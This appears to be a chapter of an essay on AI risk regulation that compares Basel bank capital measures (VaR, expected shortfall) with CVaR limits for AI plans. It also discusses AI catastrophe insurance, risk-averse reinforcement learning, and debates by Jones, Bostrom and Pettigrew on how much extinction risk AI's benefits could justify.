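The two main Basel measures give nearly the same result for normally distributed losses but very different results for the plans, where a small chance of extinction accounts for much of the expected loss. Solvency II's VaR does distinguish A from B, because its 0.5% tail is narrower than B's 0.9% chance of extinction. The two expected-shortfall rules give opposite answers about whether A or C is safer, so an AI regulator who copied a tail level from finance would be choosing between A and C without intending to.

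### The case against expected shortfall

David Rowe, a risk-management consultant, argued against the change in 2012 because he thought data from the far tail were too sparse to support the average that expected shortfall requires.

Suppose a bank's seven worst daily losses in a year of 250 trading days are $20 million, $15 million, $12 million, $10 million, $9 million, $8 million and $8 million. Its 99% VaR is the third-worst loss, $12 million. Its 97.5% expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 6.25 days, $12.2 million. If the worst loss had been $60 million, VaR would still be $12 million, but expected shortfall would be $18.6 million.

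This is what the Basel Committee wanted, because the bank's worst loss now affects the estimate. It also worries Rowe, because one day has raised the estimate by half, and nobody can tell from a single year whether such a day comes once a year or once in twenty years. The Committee expected its new measure to be generally more stable than VaR and often less sensitive to extreme observations, but the example doesn't support this. The wider tail does help, since at the 99% level expected shortfall would have nearly doubled, from $16.4 million to $32.4 million.

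Rowe's objection is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for expected shortfall, but a weak reason to prefer VaR, which stays steady in this example only because it ignores the $60 million day. The objection is stronger for AI than for banks, because there are no past losses from extinction to average, so the estimate rests entirely on judgment.

### Where the Committee kept value-at-risk

Banks calculate capital from expected shortfall, but supervisors still test their models with VaR. Under chapter MAR32 of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank counts the days in the past 250 on which its loss exceeded its one-day VaR at the 99% level. An accurate model leads to 2.5 such days on average. The count affects a multiplier on the bank's capital:

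| Days with losses above VaR | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.70 |
| 9 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 2.00 |

If there are ten or more such days in a year, the supervisor may also bar the bank from using its model. The increase starts small because even an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more such days in a year.

The test doesn't measure how large the losses are. A bank that estimates its VaR correctly can pass every year even if it underestimates the losses beyond VaR by half. The Committee adopted expected shortfall because VaR leaves out the size of extreme losses, but it kept a test that leaves it out too. It also kept a multiplier of at least 1.5, so it does not treat expected shortfall alone as enough capital.

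Default risk is a more awkward exception for anyone who cites banking in support of CVaR. Chapter MAR33 of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to measure it by VaR at the 99.9% level over one year. But a company either defaults or it doesn't, so the loss comes all at once, like the loss from extinction, and VaR handles such losses especially badly.

Suppose a bank holds a single bond with a 0.05% chance of default in a year. Its 99.9% VaR is zero, while its expected shortfall at the same level is half of what it would lose in a default. Real portfolios usually contain many issuers, which makes the total loss less all-or-nothing, and the rules require models to reflect large exposures to one issuer. Neither helps an AI regulator, because extinction is a single event and a plan has a single probability of causing it.

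The Committee concedes that validating these default models directly by standard backtesting "will not be possible". The bank and its supervisor must instead rely on stress tests, scenarios and checks of how the result changes with the assumptions. These tests must include events worse than any in the historical record.

Bank supervisors already use a tail estimate that they cannot check directly. That weakens the argument that an AI regulator must wait for a track record, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. Banks can estimate default probabilities from past defaults, and the rules require at least five years of data, whereas an AI regulator has no comparable records.

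Under the default rules, no bank may assume that an issuer has less than a 0.03% chance of default in a year, however safe it looks. Rules for AI could easily adopt a similar floor on the assumed chance of extinction, which would build in the reserve for unforeseen disasters suggested earlier. With a floor of 0.03%, even a plan that its developer called perfectly safe would have a CVaR of 3 at the 99% level.

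### Risks with too little data

Banks now have to calculate expected shortfall for a period of stress, so that a few calm years don't reduce the figure. Many of today's prices have no long history, so the calculation uses a smaller set of prices that do:

1. The bank finds the 12 months, in a record going back at least to 2007, that would have been worst for its present portfolio.
2. It calculates expected shortfall for those months using only the prices with long histories.
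3. It multiplies the result by the ratio of today's expected shortfall with all prices to today's expected shortfall with the smaller set. The ratio cannot be below 1.

If the smaller set gives $100 million for the worst period and $40 million for the past year, and the full set gives $50 million for the past year, the stressed figure is $100 million × 50/40 = $125 million. The smaller set's figure must also average at least 75% of the full set's, and here it is 80% (40/50).

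Some prices are too poorly recorded for this method. For each one, the bank must find a stress scenario at least as cautious as a loss at the 97.5% confidence level in a period of stress. If the supervisor accepts none of the bank's scenarios, the bank must use the maximum possible loss.

This is the part of the Basel rules most worth considering for AI, because it puts the burden of ignorance on the firm that wants to take the risk. A developer with an incentive to submit a low estimate would have to persuade the regulator to accept it or else use the maximum loss. But the fallback works in banking because the maximum is often modest. A bank that buys a bond for $10 million can lose no more than $10 million on it. For an AI plan that could cause extinction, the maximum is 100 on the loss scale, so every such plan would fail a CVaR limit of 10 until its developer produced a scenario that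 the regulator accepted. The rule would then amount to a ban with an exemption, and the regulator would need to decide openly whether it wanted such a ban.

Using the scenario still requires probabilities. Somebody has to decide roughly how likely the scenario is to judge whether it is as cautious as a 97.5% loss.

The Committee also limits how much banks can count on gains in one market to offset losses in another, because this offsetting can fail in a crisis. A bank calculates expected shortfall for all its positions together, then separately for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit. It averages the combined figure with the sum of the separate ones. If the combined figure is $60 million and the separate ones add up to $100 million, the result is $80 million.

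An AI regulator could use the same compromise when nobody knows whether laboratories would fail together. In the earlier example of ten laboratories that might each cause a recoverable catastrophe, the joint CVaR at the 99.9% level was 5 if no two laboratories ever failed together and 50 if all ten always did. The equally weighted average is 27.5. Equal weights have no deep justification in banking or here, but they prevent a developer from claiming the full benefit of an assumption it cannot prove.

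### Slow adoption

More than fourteen years after the 2012 proposal, the largest financial centres have still not finished the change:

- **United States.** On March 19, 2026, three agencies proposed to replace their VaR-based measure with one based on expected shortfall, which the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes as better at accounting for tail risk. The comment period ended on June 18, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on December 1 that she expected to finalise the wider package shortly. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that she gave no date.
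- **European Union.** The European Commission postponed the rules twice, most recently to January 1, 2027. The second delay was the last that its powers allowed, according to a document from the Council of the EU. In June 2026, the Commission adopted changes to offset the rules' extra capital cost for three years, as A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026) explains. Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object.
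- **United Kingdom.** Most of the new rules start on January 1, 2027, but those for market-risk models start a year later, according to HM Treasury. In June 2026, Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), proposed further revisions. They include changes for activities with little trading data and a longer monitoring period for one of the tests of banks' models, as MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026) reports.

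Competition explains much of the delay. The PRA's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) attributes an earlier postponement to uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would act and to concern for competitiveness and growth. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III market risk rules* (2026) stresses that European banks must compete on equal terms. A country that limited the tail risk of its own AI laboratories would face the same worry, and probably a stronger one, since banking supervisors had at least already agreed on the measure.

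Banks have also been reluctant to use the models that rely on expected shortfall. They can use a standard formula instead, which spares them extra tests and the risk of losing permission to use the models. The American proposal makes the standard formula the default, and Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes that a bank would need approval for its models one trading desk at a time. The Committee used expected shortfall to help set the standard formula's risk weights, but a bank that relies on the formula does not have to estimate its own expected shortfall. AI developers offered a choice between estimating CVaR and following a list of required precautions might well choose the list.

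### A price on risk, not a limit

A bank with an expected shortfall of $125 million can keep its positions if it holds enough capital, and it can usually double its risk if it also doubles its capital. Basel's expected shortfall therefore works more like a price on tail risk than a cap. A regulator who rejected every AI plan with a CVaR above 10 would be using the measure as a cap, and the Basel rules provide little evidence of how well that would work.

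The more fundamental difference is that a bank's capital pays for losses after they happen, so it may still cover the loss if the bank's model is somewhat wrong. If the capital runs out, other people bear the rest, and the economy recovers. No amount of capital can make up for extinction, so an AI plan can protect people only by preventing it.

Still, the reason bank supervisors care about severity also applies to AI. The owners of a bank or an AI company have little reason to care how large a loss is once it has ruined the firm, but depositors, taxpayers and the public do.

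Bank supervisors can also learn from failure. A bank sees 250 daily results a year, about six of them in the worst 2.5%. After the losses of the crisis, the Committee could find out which assumptions had failed and change course. For extinction risk, an AI regulator would be reckless to start with a simple probability cap and improve it as smaller incidents revealed its faults, because the first clear evidence that the cap had ignored the wrong outcomes might be extinction itself. So if severity ought to affect the rule, the regulator should include it from the start.

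### Insuring AI catastrophes

Insurance could put a price on AI developers' risks much as capital rules do for banks, because a developer with a more dangerous plan would pay a higher premium. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) focus on AI agents, which plan and act with little or no human oversight. They think insurers could offer billions of dollars in coverage by 2030 if the industry cooperates.

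Trout and colleagues describe several obstacles to insuring AI agents. Insurers normally offer limited cover at first and expand it as they collect claims data. But the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so claims data soon describe systems that customers no longer use. Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums partly on tests of the AI systems. Agents' abilities are also improving faster than their reliability, and the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. A flaw in one model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, but insurers depend on most customers not making a claim in the same year.

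Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. Insurers could make it worse by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. For the largest risks, including biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI, they propose other arrangements:

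- a mutual insurer owned by the developers of the most capable models
- catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens
- special liability rules
- government backstops, under which the state pays losses above a certain level.

These arrangements could work for disasters that cost billions, and a government could perhaps cover some that cost trillions. They could not cover even the recoverable catastrophe in the worked example. If that catastrophe killed 400 million people and each death were valued at $10 million, the loss would be $4 quadrillion, more than 30 times the world's annual output.

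Extinction creates a further problem, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer could promise to cover extinction at no cost to itself, so competition would push the premium for it towards zero. Suppose insurers could somehow pay for recoverable catastrophes in full. Plan A has a 0.9% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and Plan B has a 0.1% chance, so B's premium would be about a ninth of A's, although B is nine times as likely to cause extinction.

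## Benefits that a tail-focused rule does not see

Insurance premiums and bank capital requirements reflect only what may go wrong. That does little harm when somebody else weighs the benefits, as a bank does when it decides whether a trade is worth the capital. A regulator who ranked AI plans by CVaR alone would ignore the benefits. If Plan A also cured most diseases in the 99% of futures without a catastrophe, its CVaR at the 99% level would still be 14.5. A plan with the same worst 1% that cured nothing would rank equal to it, and a plan to build no AI would rank above both, with a CVaR of 0.

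### Objective, limit or penalty

Suppose Plan A brings a benefit of 2 and Plan C a benefit of 1, measured on the same scale as the losses, but only if no catastrophe occurs. The expected benefits are 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for A and 0.9595 × 1 ≈ 0.96 for C. A regulator could use CVaR as the objective, as a limit, or as a penalty with weight λ.

| Rule, with CVaR at 99% | Plan A | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
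| Minimise CVaR | 14.5 | 9.75 | C |
| Maximise expected benefit, CVaR at most 15 | 1.98 | 0.96 | A |
| Maximise expected benefit, CVaR at most 10 | fails | 0.96 | C |
| Maximise expected benefit − 0.1 × CVaR | 0.53 | −0.02 | A |
| Maximise expected benefit − 0.3 × CVaR | −2.37 | −1.97 | C |

If the regulator minimises CVaR, the benefits of A cannot change the choice, however large they are. A limit on CVaR works like Telser's rule, with CVaR in place of the probability of disaster, so the regulator uses benefits to choose among the plans that meet the limit. With a penalty, λ is the expected benefit that society would give up to lower CVaR by one point. The choice changes at a λ of about 0.215, where 1.98 − 14.5λ = 0.9595 − 9.75λ.

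At that value of λ, however, both plans score about −1.1, and building nothing scores 0. Plan A beats building nothing only if λ is below 0.137, and Plan C only if λ is below 0.098. A regulator who can stop development would therefore choose Plan A when λ is below 0.137 and building nothing when it is higher, and would never choose Plan C. Plan C is the best choice only if the regulator can't stop development, perhaps because other countries would continue.

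If the benefits were swapped, C would rank first at the 99% level for every λ, since it would have the higher expected benefit and the lower CVaR. At the 95% level, where A has the lower CVaR, the choice would change from C to A at λ = 0.44.

Most of C's recoverable catastrophes fall outside the worst 1% of outcomes, so they still count against C here only through the missed benefit. Subtracting each plan's expected loss from its expected benefit corrects this. With A's benefit again at 2, the correction raises the switching price at the 99% level from 0.215 to 0.237.

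### Which penalties are safe to use

In *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean–Risk Models*, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński asked whether a rule that trades the average outcome against a measure of risk, with gains and losses on one scale, could ever rank a plan above one that dominates it to second order. One plan dominates another to second order if its CVaR is at least as low at every tail level.

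A rule with a CVaR penalty never ranks a plan above one that dominates it. The average outcome is the CVaR when the tail is the whole distribution, so the dominating plan does at least as well on both parts of the score, whatever the value of λ. If the rule has a single best plan, no other available plan dominates it.

A common variant penalises the gap between the average outcome and the tail average. If m is the average outcome and T is the average of the worst outcomes, the score is

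m − λ(m − T) = (1 − λ)m + λT

This is safe only for λ up to 1, because a larger λ gives the average outcome a negative weight.

Variance and standard deviation fail the test in general, which matters for a formula that Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, offer to firms weighing AI investments. Their risk-adjusted value is

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here X is the financial return, σ(X) is its standard deviation and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Standard deviation counts an unexpected gain as risk. With λ = 1, Plan A's benefits and losses give it a risk-adjusted value of −1.5. Now suppose the plan also brings an extra benefit of 1,000 in 1% of futures, none of which include a catastrophe. No future is worse than before, but the risk-adjusted value falls to −87.7. If a CVaR penalty of the same weight replaces the standard deviation penalty, the extra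 benefit raises the risk-adjusted value from −12.7 to −2.7.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that E(X) covers only the firm's own returns unless somebody adds the harm to others. They also suggest that firms underestimate their aversion to risk, or the spread of outcomes, when enthusiasm for AI is high. The formula may suit a firm comparing ordinary investments, but it is a poor model for a regulator because it leaves out most of the harm from a catastrophe and penalises a cure for cancer for being unlikely.

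### Agents that miss the safe route

Even a CVaR limit can keep a search from finding a good plan. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. An agent trained only on the worst 5% of its attempts learns nothing from the other 95%, even if it found a better strategy in one of them. In 2022, Ido Greenberg and co-authors called this "blindness to success".

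*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated maze with two routes to the goal. The short route passes a place where a guard occasionally appears and imposes a cost far above the safety limit. The longer route has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that had to keep the CVaR of its costs below the limit should have learned the long route. When the guard appeared rarely enough, the agent took neither route and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues reason that the agent overestimated the long route's cost and so explored too cautiously.

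The remedy makes the agent optimistic while it explores, without loosening the limit on its final behaviour. Several neural networks estimate the cost of each action, and more disagreement between them indicates more uncertainty about that action. During training, a separate exploring policy uses a reward estimate near the top of the plausible range and a tail-cost estimate near the bottom, so it tries actions with uncertain results. The policy gives costs more weight when they exceed the limit and less when they don't. With this method, the agent found the long route. It also improved the balance of reward and cost in simulated robot navigation and in managing a building's energy use.

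Training on a spectral measure, as *Beyond CVaR* does, is another possible remedy if the measure also gives weight to outcomes outside the tail, because good attempts then affect the training objective.

A simulated agent survives its mistakes, so regulators could copy this kind of optimism only where failure is recoverable. They might, for example, allow confined trials of a new system before deciding that its whole class is too dangerous.

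### How much risk the upside could justify

The size of the benefit matters most when the choice is between building very advanced AI and not building it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, or make consumption infinite immediately, and asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking. A year of life is worth about $250,000 in the model, or six times an average American's yearly consumption. The acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and on whether AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

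| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from consuming more. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life and does not shrink as people get richer.

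Giving the future more weight doesn't always lower the acceptable risk in the model. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change the death rate, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Longer lives benefit every later generation too. Jones gives a simple case with no discounting, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would then accept a 50% risk of extinction.

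Jones offers these figures as illustrations and admits an important limitation. In the model, the certain death of 10% of people is as bad as a 10% chance that everybody dies, though many people think the second is worse. If loss is measured as the percentage of people who die, CVaR at the 99% level is 10 for the first case and 100 for the second.

Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025, a correction to the code revealed cases where some pause is best.

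Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a bolder case based on the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be about 33%.

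The next step is to ask how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the risk at the start, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ today's death rate (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after success (1/1,400). The best delay is

t = (1/r) × log[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these delays:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
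|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk reaches 19%. A 1% cap would require a far longer wait. Bostrom then adds discounting, risk aversion, safety tests and changing rates of progress. With these additions, it is often best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can study the real system. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but does not recommend a policy, partly because a badly run pause could drive development into secret or military projects.

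In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and Bostrom's model implies that people his age should prefer an earlier launch than younger people do. But he fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65.

Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also questioned its focus on people now alive. A reply in the discussion conceded that this was not the view to endorse all things considered. This is a large concession, since Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

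The paper is also open to criticism because Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, but never estimates how likely such progress is. If people knew that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, waiting 50 years would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years does now.

### The deaths that delay allows

In the worked example, a plan to build nothing has a CVaR of 0 because only catastrophes count as losses. Bostrom argues that building nothing isn't safe, since about 170,000 people die every day and some of them might live if AI arrived sooner.

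Counting those deaths changes the comparison. If we measure loss in deaths and set extinction at 100, each point is 80 million deaths, and a year of ordinary deaths scores 0.78. If AI would immediately prevent all ordinary deaths, and a ten-year delay would remove all danger from AI, the delay would still score 7.8, which is worse than a recoverable catastrophe.

| Rule | Delay that is as bad as launching Plan A now |
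|---|---|
| Expected loss | 68 days |
| CVaR at 99% | 19 years |

CVaR is a hundred times as patient because it multiplies Plan A's expected loss by 100 and leaves a certain loss unchanged.

CVaR no longer favors delay in this way if the benefits of AI are uncertain. If there is only a 10% chance that AI would prevent the deaths, the expected loss from a ten-year delay falls to 0.78. Its CVaR at the 99% level is still 7.8, because AI would have prevented the deaths in all of the worst 1% of outcomes. CVaR therefore exaggerates both speculative cures and speculative disasters. A probability cap has the same problem, because a 10% chance of losing 620 million lives through delay would break a 1% cap on any loss as large as a recoverable catastrophe.

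Delay could also leave humanity exposed to other dangers. If delay carried a 0.2% chance of extinction from a war or pandemic that AI would have prevented, that risk alone would make its CVaR at the 99% level at least 20, compared with 14.5 for Plan A.

Subtracting the same number from every loss lowers every plan's CVaR by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged, so moving the zero point does not solve the problem. The comparison depends on whether the regulator counts the same kinds of death under every option. A regulator setting rules for developers can reasonably count only the harm they cause, as is done in most safety law, but one choosing between launching and waiting has to count preventable deaths under both options.

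The result then depends largely on the severity scale. If the scale also counts the 10^16 future lives lost to extinction in Bostrom's older estimate, a decade of ordinary deaths scores about 0.000006, and almost any reduction in extinction risk is worth the wait.

### Pettigrew's argument for extinction

If a possible future is worse than extinction, a cautious rule can favour extinction. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) directs this argument at longtermists, who think that protecting the long-term future is the most urgent priority. It compares two imaginary charities, one that makes extinction slightly less likely and one that works for a painless end to humanity. It measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

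| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The weights in the last column follow Buchak's theory with r(P) = P^1.5. Pettigrew calls this moderate caution: a birdwatcher with this attitude would take a guaranteed 35 new species over an even chance of 100 or none. The argument then goes:

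1. Either charity can change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion.
2. Preventing extinction therefore makes both the happy future and the miserable one more likely.
3. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so prevention has a higher expected value, by about a billion years of extremely happy life.
4. A cautious chooser gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one. Making both more likely then does more harm than good.
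5. The cautious chooser should therefore support the charity that hastens extinction.

Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who are not cautious themselves. If three of eight roped climbers would rather turn back than risk a serious fall, Pettigrew thinks their leader should turn back, because someone whose decision could harm others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Pettigrew doesn't say that anyone should act on the conclusion, and expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject longtermists' view of value or their consequentialism.

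The assumption about the miserable future is the easiest to challenge. Critics doubt that this future is as likely as 1 in 10 million, since rulers with total control over their subjects could as easily make them happy. With an exponent of 1.5, the result reverses if the probability is below about 1 in 24 million or if the happy future is three times as good as assumed. A higher exponent, which represents more caution, restores it. The result also weakens if the charities spend some of their money on improving any future in which humanity survives, though with an exponent of 2 it holds even if the improvement is large.

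Other critics reject the decision theory. They argue that its appeal rests partly on how people ordinarily feel about risk, yet most people would think it mad to end the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a miserable future. Pettigrew answers that expected-utility theory also gives absurd advice about the distant future, such as choosing a tiny increase in the chance of a long future over saving a million lives now.

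Teru Thomas raised a more technical objection, that the theory can favour one option when everyone prefers another. In Pettigrew's example, Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is slightly averse to it. The first option gives Ann an even chance of gaining 12 units of welfare or losing 8, and gives Bob nothing. The second gives Bob the gamble and Ann 1 unit for certain. Both prefer the first option, but the second has the higher total however the coin lands. Pettigrew replies that any sensible theory that adds up welfare would also rank the second option higher, so the objection applies equally to longtermists. Pettigrew attributes the conflict to differences in attitudes to risk, but the philosopher Jacob Nebel has shown that it can arise even when everyone is equally cautious.

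Minimising CVaR leads to Pettigrew's conclusion without Buchak's theory. With these numbers, it favours the charity that hastens extinction at every tail mass from about 1 in 10 million to 99.999%, a range that includes every level in common use. The conclusion is also harder to overturn than under Buchak's theory. The happy future is outside the tail at these levels, so making it a million times better would change nothing. At the 95% level, a chance of about 1 in 100 million of the miserable future is enough for CVaR to favour hastening extinction.

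The worked example avoids this only because its scale ends at extinction. A regulator who adds outcomes worse than extinction to the scale should not minimise CVaR alone. If the regulator instead uses CVaR as a penalty on expected value, preventing extinction remains the better choice when λ is below about 1 at the 99% level, or below about 5.5 at the 95% level.
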